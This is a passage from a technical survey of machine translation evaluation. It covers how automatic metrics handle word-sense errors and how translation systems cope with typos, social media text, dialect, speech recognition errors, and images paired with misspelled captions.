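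They scored the translations with BLEU, COMET, chrF++ and BERTScore. The chrF++ metric counts the character sequences and words that a translation shares with the reference. BERTScore compares the embeddings of the words in the two texts, so words with similar meanings can count as near matches.

They used Kendall's tau to compare each metric's ranking of the systems with the ranking by DiBiMT accuracy. Tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.82 means the rankings agree on 91% of the pairs, and a tau of 0 means they agree on half.

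| Test set and metric | German | Spanish | Italian | Russian | Chinese | Bulgarian | Dutch | Slovene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores-200, BLEU | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Flores-200, COMET | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Medline-2022, BLEU | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.47 | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Medline-2022, COMET | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.51 | not covered | not covered | not covered |

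Most of the correlations are high. The exception is Chinese on Flores-200, where the agreement is little better than chance. COMET's correlations are not consistently higher than BLEU's. Martelli and colleagues warn against concluding that the metrics detect disambiguation errors. A system that handles ambiguous words well probably translates everything else better too, and its general quality alone could put it near the top of both rankings.

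The values in the table are consistent with a comparison of ten systems, except for Bulgarian, with eight, and Slovene, with nine. These counts match the study's ten open translation models, two of which don't cover Bulgarian and one of which doesn't cover Slovene. The comparison therefore probably left out DeepL and the language models, and it is unclear whether the agreement would hold among the strongest systems.

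DiBiMT accuracy rises by more than 15 points from the smallest to the largest NLLB model, while all four metrics show only modest gains. Most metrics also rank M2M100 differently than DiBiMT does. Martelli and colleagues think that M2M100 may produce good translations in general but struggle with ambiguous words.

The experiment cannot show whether the metrics penalize wrong senses too little or Flores-200 and Medline-2022 contain too few difficult words for such errors to affect the scores much. Scoring the DiBiMT translations with BLEU would help separate the two explanations, but DiBiMT has no reference translations.

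### How neural metrics score word-sense errors

Researchers test a metric by giving it two translations of the same sentence, one with a known error, and checking which gets the higher score. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 such examples, covering 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error.

Amrhein and colleagues built the word-sense examples from the German and Russian parts of MuCoW. In one, the German source is a question about the meaning of *Brühe*, and the reference is "What does 'stock' mean?" The metric has to choose between "What does 'vegetable stock' mean?" and "What does 'penny stock' mean?" *Brühe* is a broth, so only the first is right, but the English reference fits both, and a metric can choose correctly only if it uses the source. They used this short question because a longer English sentence might have revealed the meaning. They also checked by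 hand that each added word, such as "vegetable" or "penny", pointed clearly to one sense.

*Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) reports results for metrics from 2022 and 2023 as (right choices − wrong choices) / all choices, counting ties as wrong. The table converts these results into the percentage of right choices. Guessing would give 50%. The word's more frequent sense is correct in half of the examples, and its less frequent sense is correct in the other half.

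| Metric | Compares the translation with | More frequent sense correct | Less frequent sense correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | reference | 61% | 39% |
| MetricX-23 | reference | 61% | 39% |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 78% | 52% |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | source and reference | 78% | 62% |
| COMETKiwi | source | 87% | 69% |
| XCOMET-QE-Ensemble | source | 87% | 74% |
| MetricX-23-QE-b | source | 82% | 75% |

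BERTScore and MetricX-23 choose the more frequent sense about 61% of the time, whichever sense is right, because they don't take the source sentence as input. COMET-22 does, but its accuracy on the less frequent senses is close to chance. The metrics that don't use a reference do best, but all of them are more accurate on frequent senses, the same bias that translation systems show on DiBiMT.

This test is unusually hard for metrics that use a reference, because Amrhein and colleagues deliberately made the reference useless. In ordinary scoring, the reference usually contains a suitable word. Another part of ACES is closer to ordinary scoring and to the example with "snake" and the two synonyms. A program replaced a noun in the reference with a more specific one, such as "labrador" for "dog", and the metric had to score a correct paraphrase higher than the altered reference. BLEU did so in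 only 8% of cases, COMET-22 in 85% and COMETKiwi in 87%. Neural metrics are therefore much better than BLEU at recognising a good translation with different wording.

Neural metrics have not eliminated the problem with synonyms. In one example, the reference mentions a dinosaur's "claws". One correct translation also uses "claws", another uses "talons", and a wrong one uses "crumbs". Across three kinds of error, neural metrics that use a reference ranked the correct translation above the wrong one 11 to 22 percentage points less often when the correct one contained a synonym instead of the reference's word. Metrics without a reference did slightly better with synonyms.

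Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, measured how much COMET depends on the reference by taking good translations and replacing either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For German to English, the average score was 0.89 with the right inputs, 0.85 with the wrong source and 0.43 with the wrong reference. Across the language pairs, replacing the reference changed the score more than ten times as much as replacing the source. This shows that the score mostly reflects similarity to the reference, though replacing a whole sentence doesn't show how COMET reacts to a single wrong word.

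### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested newer metrics on Classical Chinese, where translation systems often mistakenly choose a word's modern meaning. They made translations with GPT-4o-mini, introduced one error into each, and kept 1,031 pairs after two annotators checked the changes. In one pair, "looking very serious" becomes "looking very colorful", which reflects the modern sense of a Chinese word. In another, "crow" becomes "pigeon".

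Every metric gave a correct translation a higher score than an unrelated one or one with its words shuffled. But only the version of MetricX-24 that compares a translation with its reference reliably detected the modern senses, and BLEU, chrF and COMET missed wrong words such as "pigeon". BLEU probably missed them because the references are James Legge's 19th-century translations. If GPT-4o-mini's original word didn't match Legge's, replacing it with a wrong word breaks no matching sequence and doesn't lower the score. The neural metrics' training data did not include Classical Chinese, so these metrics may do better on modern languages.

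*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, compares automatic scores with human judgements. The two mostly agree. But when a system mistranslates only the key word of a sentence, human judges give the translation a low score, while its automatic scores are much higher because almost everything else is correct. Equal weighting of words therefore affects other metrics besides BLEU.

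Some systems now also use a metric to choose among many candidate translations. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that automatic scores may favour such systems, and said that the official ranking would rely on human judges. Choosing with a metric might help with ambiguous words, since the right word is often among the candidates. But a metric that favours frequent senses would reject some of the right words.

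Moghe and colleagues had several language models judge translations without giving them any examples, and the models did worse on ACES than COMET did. One OpenAI model used only seven different scores for the whole collection, so many pairs tied, and ties counted as errors. These models are several years old, so the results are weak evidence of how well language models judge translations in 2026.

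A metric that marked the wrong words, instead of giving the whole sentence one score, would make a mistranslated word easier to find. Moghe and colleagues tested metrics on this task, counting a marking as correct only if it exactly matched the annotated error, and the best metric reached an F1 of only 26.9 out of 100. In 2026, WMT's evaluation tasks included error marking, and WMT again invited researchers to submit challenge sets for testing the metrics.

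### What BLEU is still useful for

BLEU detects some serious faults more often than neural metrics do. A multilingual system sometimes writes in a language related to the one requested, such as Marathi instead of Hindi. On the ACES examples of this error, BLEU scored the translation in the right language higher 83% of the time, compared with 34% for COMET-22 and 32% for COMETKiwi. The comparison is a little unfair to the neural metrics, because the wrong-language text was a human translation and the other was a machine translation that may have contained errors. BLEU also detected added text more often than COMET-22 did (87% against 67%).

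*BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) tried to combine the strengths of BLEU and COMET. On a weighted total over all ACES categories, which can range from −29.1 to 29.1, COMET scored 9.8 and BLEU −2.9. A simple combination of metrics also scored 9.8, but a version of COMET with augmented training data reached 11.7.

BLEU takes little compute and needs no trained model, and anyone with the same translations, references and settings gets the same score. It is useful for checking whether a change to a system has broken anything. A sudden fall of several points on the same test set is worth investigating, since the system may be leaving out text or writing in the wrong language. A rise of 0.3 points is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that the system now translates 20 more ambiguous words correctly, or that it has replaced 20 good synonyms with the words the reference translator chose.

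## Misspelled and social media text: older and newer models compared

For several years, researchers assumed that misspelled input ruins neural translation. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) gave this view much of its support. Belinkov and Bisk added errors to French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks, then had neural systems translate them into English. For artificial errors, a program swapped two letters in every word of at least four letters, shuffled all the letters of every word, or replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard. For natural errors, they collected real misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' essays. They used these to replace every word for which they had a misspelling, about 40% of the words in the German test set.

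The table gives BLEU scores for German to English.

| System | Input | Clean | Letters swapped | Wrong keys | Letters shuffled | Natural misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus | word pieces | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| char2char | letters | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| charCNN | words built up from letters | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |

The two letter-based systems failed almost as badly as Nematus, even though a typo changes only a small part of their input. Belinkov and Bisk also gave a scrambled German paragraph to a native speaker who had never seen it. The speaker translated it without trouble, while Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its English output.

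The artificial errors were extreme, since hardly anyone makes a mistake in every word. Belinkov and Bisk found that training systems on text with errors helped only with the kind of error in the training text. After training on German text with wrong-key typos, charCNN scored 33.3 on new text with such typos but 13.9 on natural misspellings, no better than before. Adding natural misspellings to the mixture of training errors raised the latter score to 31.6 but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points. By contrast, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that another letter-based system became much more robust to natural misspellings after training on artificial ones. Peters and Martins still consider it an open question whether training on artificial errors helps with natural ones.

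### Reddit comments as a test set

Michel and Neubig (2018) argued in *MTNT* that scrambled letters are only a small part of what makes internet text hard to translate. They built a test set from Reddit comments. These are much more informal than the "noisy" collections in MuCoW, which include official documents.

To find unusual English and French comments, Michel and Neubig kept those with at least one word missing from a large collection of ordinary training text and at least one line that a language model rated less probable than 99% of the collection's sentences. They removed the most extreme cases, such as pictures made of keyboard characters, and paid professionals to translate a sample of the rest. After checking the translations, they had about 1,000 test sentences for each direction between English and French and between English and Japanese. The English sentences contain 2.18 spelling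 errors per 100 words, compared with 0.21 in the 2014 WMT news test.

Michel and Neubig trained a recurrent network on about 2.2 million English–French sentence pairs, mostly from the European Parliament. It scored 33.5 BLEU on the news test and 21.8 on the Reddit comments. Fine-tuning on 36,000 further Reddit samples raised the Reddit score to 29.7. BLEU scores on different test sets are only loosely comparable, and some of the gap was stylistic. The model overused the formal French *votre* ("your") and seldom wrote the informal *tu* ("you"), which lowers BLEU even when the meaning is right.

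Other failures were more serious. The French comment "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?" means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" The model's translation began "I do not know what is going on in the metro". The comment has no spelling mistakes, so its colloquial wording presumably caused the error.

### Four typing errors and one slope

Peters and Martins returned to artificial errors with newer systems. They took the test sentences of Flores-200 and introduced one of four typing errors into 10% to 100% of the words:

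- swapping two neighbouring letters
- dropping a letter
- typing a letter twice
- hitting a neighbouring key

They then measured how far each system's COMET score fell as the share of misspelled words rose, and summarised the fall in one number, the COMET-slope. It is the slope of the straight line that best fits the losses and passes through zero when there are no errors:

slope = Σ *x* · *d* / Σ *x*²

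Here *x* is the share of misspelled words and *d* is the change in COMET from the clean score. Suppose a system scores 88 on clean text, 86 with 20% of the words misspelled, 80 with 50% and 70 with all of them. The changes are −2, −8 and −18. The numerator is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−8) + 1 × (−18), or −22.4, and the denominator is 0.04 + 0.25 + 1, or 1.29. The slope is −17.4, so the line predicts a loss of 17.4 points if every word is misspelled, close to the actual 18.

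Because the formula squares *x*, the noisiest versions of the text have the most influence. With ten noise levels from 10% to 100%, the top three account for 64% of the denominator. The slope therefore mostly reflects text with far more errors than people normally make.

The table gives the results for English to German.

| System | Clean COMET score | Slope, swapped letters | Slope, dropped letters | Slope, doubled letters | Slope, neighbouring keys |
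|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 84.6 | −73.6 | −69.4 | −56.4 | −74.1 |
| NLLB | 87.8 | −22.5 | −22.1 | −3.7 | −26.2 |
| TowerInstruct | 88.2 | −19.4 | −18.4 | −3.2 | −28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | −3.9 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −8.2 |

On clean text, all four systems score within four points of each other. The lines predict that a swap in every word would lower OPUS-MT's score by 73.6 points and GPT-3.5's by only 3.9. With swaps in a more realistic 7% of words, the predicted losses are about 5 points for OPUS-MT, 1.6 for NLLB, 1.4 for TowerInstruct and 0.3 for GPT-3.5.

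GPT-3.5 was much less robust in Korean. For swapped letters, its slope was −20.9 for Korean to English and −4.4 for German to English. The gap between the systems was also much smaller for neighbouring-key typos in Korean, with slopes of −38.5 for OPUS-MT and −16.3 for GPT-3.5.

Flores-200 has been public since 2022, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-3.5 on. The training data may therefore include some of the test sentences, which would make it easier for the model to recover their misspelled words.

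A small slope is also weak evidence of how a model handles ambiguous words. COMET scores change little when a single word is wrong, and Peters and Martins misspelled words at random, whether or not they helped determine the meaning of others. Testing how misspellings affect the translation of ambiguous words requires errors in sentences with known ambiguous words, such as the captions that Gain and colleagues altered.

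### Why some models cope better

OPUS-MT is the smallest of the four systems and the only one that handles a single language pair. To test whether size or multilingual training explains the results, Peters and Martins compared two multilingual models of almost the same size on English to French. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters handled swapped letters about as well as the version with 3.3 billion, while M2M100 with 1.2 billion did nearly as badly as OPUS-MT. The smallest NLLB model, with 0.6 billion, fell in between. Size seems to matter somewhat within the NLLB family, but neither size nor the number of languages explains the difference between NLLB and M2M100, and Peters and Martins leave its cause open.

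Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, also found that a multilingual model can be fragile. They trained a small one on TED talks, and its English-to-French BLEU score fell 35%, from 43.1 to 28.0, when a program altered letters in 10% of the words. Mistranslating only one word in ten would lower BLEU by about a quarter, so the alterations probably also caused some errors in other words.

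Pan and colleagues then trained the model again with the same kind of error in the French half of its French-to-English data. German-to-English BLEU on misspelled input also rose, from 23.8 to 26.2, although the German training text was clean. A model can evidently carry over some of what it learns about errors from one language to another.

Large training collections may contain such errors without anyone adding them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* that this is one reason language models handle realistic typos better than purely random ones. If so, the training text could explain part of the difference between OPUS-MT and the larger systems.

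The way software splits text into pieces also has an effect, but it explains less than one might expect. Neighbouring-key errors roughly double the number of pieces per English word for both OPUS-MT and GPT-3.5, yet their English-to-French slopes are −73.4 and −8.2 respectively. GPT-3.5 evidently handles the fragmented words much better.

GPT-3.5's tokenizer splits even correctly spelled Korean words into about four pieces, and OPUS-MT's splits them into fewer than two, so one wrong key leaves more of GPT-3.5's input unchanged. Peters and Martins measured the overlap between the pieces of the clean and misspelled Korean sentences as an F1 score, where 100 means identical. With neighbouring-key errors in every word, the score was 62.8 for GPT-3.5 and 33.8 for OPUS-MT. Korean was still GPT-3.5's weakest source language, so keeping more of the input unchanged is not enough for good translation.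 Quality probably also depends on how well the model handles the language in general.

### Newer systems on Reddit comments and tweets

Peters and Martins also ran the four systems on MTNT. Its Reddit comments have no corrected version, so a low score could come from typing errors, slang or the subject matter. They therefore added MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly tweets, that annotators had corrected by hand. Between 7% and 9% of the words in the English, German and Spanish parts needed correction.

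MultiLexNorm has no reference translations, so Peters and Martins had each system translate the original and corrected versions of each post. They scored both translations against the corrected post with COMETKiwi, which needs no reference. The difference between the scores is the quality that the system loses because of the errors.

| System | Clean text (Flores-200), French to English | Reddit comments (MTNT), French to English | Points lost to errors in tweets, English to German |
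|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 89.2 | 80.1 | 6.5 |
| NLLB | 89.3 | 80.7 | 2.7 |
| TowerInstruct | 89.6 | 82.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 1.2 |

The systems are practically equal on clean French but nearly five points apart on Reddit comments. Fine-tuning on Reddit data raised OPUS-MT to 81.7 and NLLB to 82.6, but both still scored below TowerInstruct, which had no such training. The systems rank in the same order for errors in tweets, and GPT-3.5 lost the least in all four directions that Peters and Martins tested.

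For English to French, GPT-3.5's lead over OPUS-MT grows from 1.1 points on clean text to 3.8 on Reddit comments, an increase of 2.7. If 2.18% of the English words are misspelled, the slopes for swapped letters predict an increase of about 1.5. By this rough calculation, typing errors might explain about half of the extra lead, and slang and informal grammar the rest.

### When spelling correction helps

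Correcting the text before translating it is a simple alternative to building a more robust translator. Belinkov and Bisk ran misspelled text through Google's spell-checker, always accepting the first suggestion, and then through Google Translate. On text with natural misspellings, the corrections raised the BLEU score from 18.6 to 25.0 for German and from 16.7 to 21.4 for French, still far below the scores of 38.7 and 43.3 on clean text. For Czech, the score dropped from 12.3 to 11.2 because the spell-checker often offered a long list of possible word forms and the first was frequently wrong.

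Peters and Martins compared JamSpell, a fast spell-checker that uses only neighbouring words as context, with a 1.2-billion-parameter version of the language model mT5 that they trained to correct whole sentences, both for English. When at least half of the words had errors, correction with mT5 raised OPUS-MT's score by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and TowerInstruct gained less, and GPT-3.5's score fell slightly.

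A spelling corrector must choose one word before translation begins, and if it chooses wrongly, the translator can't recover the original spelling. This does little harm to OPUS-MT, which could hardly have used the misspelled word anyway. GPT-3.5 recovers most misspelled words by itself, so correction helps it little and still introduces errors.

Correcting Reddit comments with mT5 or JamSpell lowered every system's score by at least one point, probably because the comments have few misspellings and many unusual words that are correct. In TowerInstruct's translations into French, mT5 improved 29.2% of the sentences and harmed 34.5%. JamSpell affected fewer, improving 9.4% and harming 23.8%.

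Peters and Martins also calculated the effect of always picking the best of the uncorrected translation and the two corrected ones. GPT-3.5's score would rise only from 81.3 to 82.2. A perfect choice is not possible in practice, so this small gain is an upper limit for these two correctors.

### Typing errors in more languages

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open language models from 2024 and 2025, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on typing errors in up to 12 languages. Their program, MulTypo, generates errors based on each language's keyboard layout. It alters longer words more often, puts most errors in the middle or at the end of a word, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. Volunteers and paid participants judged its errors more natural than random ones in most of the languages, though not in Arabic.

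The type of error clearly affected translation quality. With errors in 70% of the words, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 29.7 on Flores-200 when the errors came from MulTypo, 24.2 when they were random, and 22.5 when they came from real Wikipedia edits. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so they are not all typos.

The next table shows how much the average score changed when 10% of the words had errors. The averages cover all the tasks in the study, including arithmetic and reading comprehension as well as translation.

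| Language of the input | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% |
| Greek | +0.2% | −6.5% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% |
| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% |
| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% |

Both model families lost about a tenth or more of their score in Hindi and Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to the amount of training text and to the script, but Russian has plenty of text and was Gemma's weakest language. In translation, Gemma handled errors better when translating from English than into English, which fits the table because the errors were always in the source text.

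Larger Gemma models lost less than smaller ones (3.7% for the largest and 9.9% for the smallest), but Qwen showed no such trend. None of the typing-error tests described here includes a leading 2026 model. Such a model would probably lose very little on English, given how well GPT-3.5 did in 2023, but losses in other languages are harder to predict because results for Korean, Hindi and Bengali were weaker.

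### Slang and the question of a correct translation

Social media text, unlike typing errors, raises the question of whether a translation should keep the unusual spelling. An English translator could write "yes" or "yesss" for the French comment "ouiii", and a test has to treat one of them as correct. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the instructions that translators followed for four test sets of social media text on 12 features, including spelling, capital letters, hashtags and swear words. The instructions for the most formal set, RoCS-MT, and the least formal, PFSMB, agreed on only five of them.

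On a collection of French tweets, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters left out the user names at the beginning, while the reference translations kept them. Adding instructions to the request raised its COMET score by up to about 9 points without any change in how well it understood French. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost points by refusing up to 8% of the requests on some sets, usually because of offensive content. Michel and Neubig published no instructions for their translators, so some of the difference between systems on MTNT may also be stylistic.

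Instructions did not help where a model misread the text. In the French post "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila je te rendrez heureus", "stoplé" is a phonetic spelling of *s'il te plaît* ("please"). With or without instructions, Gemma 2 translated the post as "Thomas stopped, quit Nabila, I will make you happy". It correctly translated "heureus", a misspelling of *heureux*, as "happy", but took "stoplé" for a form of "stop". "Quit" is also a poor choice, because the post asks Thomas to leave Nabila.

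*Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) reports that even large models may struggle with slang, newly coined words and the tone of short posts. It covers more than 10,000 samples and over 20 models, and separately measures how often a model translates slang and newly coined words successfully. A model may have to interpret a new slang word from context alone, whereas a misspelled word still resembles the intended one.

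### Dialect and speech

Dialect words cause a similar difficulty. In the Tsugaru dialect of northern Japan, for example, *taigi* means "annoying", which is *mendokusai* in standard Japanese. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) used four language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to translate speakers' versions of the same sentences in 20 dialects and in standard Japanese into English. For written input, the models' BLEU scores on dialect were between 73% and 86% of their scores on standard Japanese.

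For spoken input, the figure was between 64% and 78%. This comparison is less controlled because people recorded the dialect sentences while a speech synthesiser produced the standard ones, so some of the loss may come from the difference between real and synthetic voices.

Spontaneous speech also contains hesitations, false starts and corrections. For *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) had people translate 80 passages from English telephone conversations into eight languages, keeping these features. They tested several systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. False starts and self-corrections lowered the scores most, while sounds like "uh" mattered less. When systems failed to reproduce these features, they usually left them out. Whether an omission is an error depends on the purpose of the translation, since many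 readers of subtitles would prefer the shorter version.

Many speech translation systems first convert speech to text and then translate the text, so any recognition errors end up in the text being translated. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) gives typical word error rates of 1% to 3% for clearly read English, 5% to 10% or more for spontaneous speech, and 20% to 50% for meetings recorded with distant microphones. The share of wrong words in meeting transcripts can therefore be several times higher than in the tweets that Peters and Martins used.

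Recognition errors also differ from typos in that they usually produce real words. *PiDA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a Vietnamese example in which the software transcribed *ít* ("little") as *ích* ("useful"). A dedicated Vietnamese-to-English model then produced "break up usefully or without effect" where the speaker had said "with little or no effect". A spell-checker would not flag *ích*, because only the rest of the sentence shows that it is wrong.

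This translator scored 33.0 BLEU on clean transcripts, 26.3 on the output of a speech recogniser that got about 9% of the words wrong on the training recordings, and 22.4 on the output of a weaker one that got 15% wrong. Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned the translator on text in which a program had replaced some syllables with similar-sounding ones. This raised the 26.3 to 28.3, compared with 27.5 after random replacements, but most of the loss from recognition errors remained. The fine-tuned model also scored slightly higher on clean text and translated the *ích* sentence correctly.

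A wrong word can also change what a question is about. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, the speech recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated, similar-sounding word. The model answered "heat" when given the faulty transcript, but correctly answered "fungus" when given the accurate one.

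## Ambiguity, noise and pictures in one experiment: English to Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam

The caption "a profssional tnnis curt" misspells both the ambiguous word and the clue to its meaning, so a photograph of the court should help. Gain and colleagues tested this in a study first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025. They added pictures to a strong text-only translation model and deliberately misspelled the captions. Earlier researchers had found that many multimodal systems hardly used their pictures when the captions were clean.

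### Earlier tests with the wrong picture

Swapping a caption's picture for another caption's can show whether a system uses the picture. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, Elliott (2018) tested three existing English-to-German systems trained on Multi30K, a collection of photographs with captions in several languages. Elliott had each system translate 1,014 captions with the right pictures, then shuffled the pictures five times and repeated the test. The table gives Meteor scores. Like BLEU, Meteor measures similarity to a reference translation, but it also counts some variant forms of a word as matches.

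| How the system uses the picture | Right pictures | Shuffled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the embeddings of the German words | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Sets the starting state of the decoder | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Attends to regions of the picture for each word | 55.0 | 53.3 |

The shuffling made a statistically significant difference to the last two systems but not to the first. It also affected the probability given to the reference translation, but only for the system that attends to regions, which had the lowest Meteor score of the three. Elliott pointed out that the German translators had worked without seeing the photographs, so the training data did little to make systems use them.

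In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) suspected that the captions were too easy. They trained English-to-French systems on captions in which a placeholder replaced everything after the first few words, then compared Meteor scores with the right pictures, the wrong pictures and no pictures.

| Words left in the caption | Right pictures | Wrong pictures | Text-only model |
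|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 32.3 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| First 6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| First 12 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| First 20 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| All | 70.9 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

When only four words of the caption were left, the right picture raised the score by 3.7 points and a wrong one lowered it considerably, but neither made much difference when the caption was complete. *Towards Multimodal Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports the same pattern for systems that start translating before the sentence is complete. A model that Caglayan and colleagues trained on wrong pictures learned to ignore them and did as well as the text-only model.

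They also suggested that pictures could make up for errors in the source text. In one caption, a typing error had confused "son" and "song", and a model trained on captions with hidden nouns correctly wrote the French word for a child. Gain and colleagues doubted that such experiments say much about real captions, because a placeholder marks where a word is missing and real typing errors are unmarked. If a writer leaves "red" out of "chinese characters on a red vehicle", the caption is still valid, and a translator should not add the colour from the photograph. They therefore tested captions with realistic misspellings instead of placeholders.

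### How the picture enters the model

Gain and colleagues started with the pre-trained IndicTrans model, which has six encoder and six decoder layers. They fine-tuned it on the Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam captions of Visual Genome together, about 29,000 in each language. Fine-tuning without pictures raised the average BLEU score over the three languages from 30.01 to 49.08 on the random test set and from 33.84 to 48.42 on the challenge set. This text-only model beat the best earlier multimodal systems, which had averaged 43.18 and 34.99 on the two sets, so adding pictures would have to raise its scores further to show a benefit.

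Most of the multimodal models in the study use selective attention. The image network, a Vision Transformer, splits a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each word piece of the caption, the model computes how relevant each patch is and takes a weighted average of the patches. For the word "court", the patches that show the net might get most of the weight.

A gate then mixes the result with what the text encoder has produced for the same word piece:

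output = (1 − λ) · *H*_text + λ · *H*_image

λ = sigmoid(*W*_t · *H*_text + *W*_i · *H*_image)

*H*_text and *H*_image are the numbers from the text and from the weighted patches, and the model learns *W*_t and *W*_i in training. The sigmoid function maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The decoder receives only the text when λ is 0 and only the picture when λ is 1. Because λ depends on both inputs, the model could in principle set it high for an ambiguous word and low for "the".

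The researchers also tried the multimodal Transformer, which has no gate. It puts the patches and the words into one sequence, and each word attends to both. They tested each design with the whole photograph and with the marked region that the caption describes. The whole photograph gives more context, such as the players around a piece of court, but also more detail unrelated to the caption.

### The two recipes for noise

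The program removes letters and articles but never swaps or adds any. Each removal happens with a fixed probability.

| Change | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Drop an article ("a", "an", "the") | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Remove vowels | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Remove one of two identical letters in a row | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With low noise, the program first drops "a" from "a professional tennis court" with a probability of 0.2. If "a" remains, the program may still remove it as a vowel with a probability of 0.1, so the article disappears with a total probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. The program may also remove vowels from "professional" and "tennis", along with one letter of the double "s" or "n". In "court" it can only remove vowels.

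With high noise, the program either drops an article or leaves it unchanged, so "a" disappears in 30% of cases, hardly more often than before. The other words are affected much more. The published description does not make clear whether the program decides once per word or separately for each vowel, so the next table gives the chance of a change for both readings.

| Word | Low noise | High noise |
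|---|---|---|
| "tennis" | 28% or 35% | 51% or 66% |
| "court" | 10% or 19% | 30% or 51% |

The clue is more likely to change than the ambiguous word because "tennis" has a double letter. Over the whole challenge set, restoring the original captions would take about 16.5 edits per 100 words for low noise and 36 for high noise. The rates for the random test set are almost the same, at 16.5 and 35.3.

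To set the low-noise probabilities, Gain and colleagues asked people who are active on social media to rate 20 misspelled captions from 1 (unlikely to appear there) to 5 (common). They started with a probability of 0.3 for every change and lowered the probabilities until the average rating reached at least 4.5. The high-noise setting keeps the starting value of 0.3, which the raters evidently found less natural. The low-noise results are therefore a better guide to real captions than the high-noise results, which are closer to a stress test.

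The researchers also misspelled the training captions in the same way, so each model was trained on the kind of noise it was tested on. Belinkov and Bisk had found that such training helps a great deal with the same errors but little with others. The caption study does not report how a model fine-tuned on clean captions handles noisy ones, although most translation systems in use are in that situation.

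### BLEU with and without pictures

The table gives BLEU scores averaged over the three languages. The researchers did not test the multimodal Transformer with high noise because it had not scored best on any subset with low noise.

| Model | Clean: test | Clean: challenge | Low noise: test | Low noise: challenge | High noise: test | High noise: challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 49.08 | 48.42 | 45.67 | 42.75 | 42.77 | 37.06 |
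| Selective attention, marked region | 48.77 | 47.98 | 46.54 | 42.38 | 42.67 | 36.24 |
| Selective attention, whole picture | 48.86 | 47.67 | 45.52 | 42.36 | 43.05 | 36.79 |
| Multimodal Transformer, marked region | 48.97 | 47.78 | 45.61 | 42.23 | not tested | not tested |
| Multimodal Transformer, whole picture | 49.18 | 47.87 | 45.19 | 41.87 | not tested | not tested |

On the challenge set, every model with pictures scores slightly below the text-only model at every noise level, by 0.27 to 0.88 points. But pictures should help most on this set, because its captions contain ambiguous words.

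The results look similar in the individual languages. Testing the ten models with pictures in three languages gives 30 comparisons with the text-only model. On the random test set, the model with pictures scores higher in 15 of the 30, as one would expect if pictures made no difference. On the challenge set, it scores higher in two, by 0.04 points in Bengali on clean text and by 0.21 in Hindi with low noise.

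The 28 wins for text-only models are not independent evidence that pictures do harm, because all the comparisons at one noise level in one language use the same text-only model. If that model happened to train well, it would beat several rivals at once. The researchers report one random seed and no range of scores from repeated training. A safer reading is that pictures gave no benefit on ambiguous captions.

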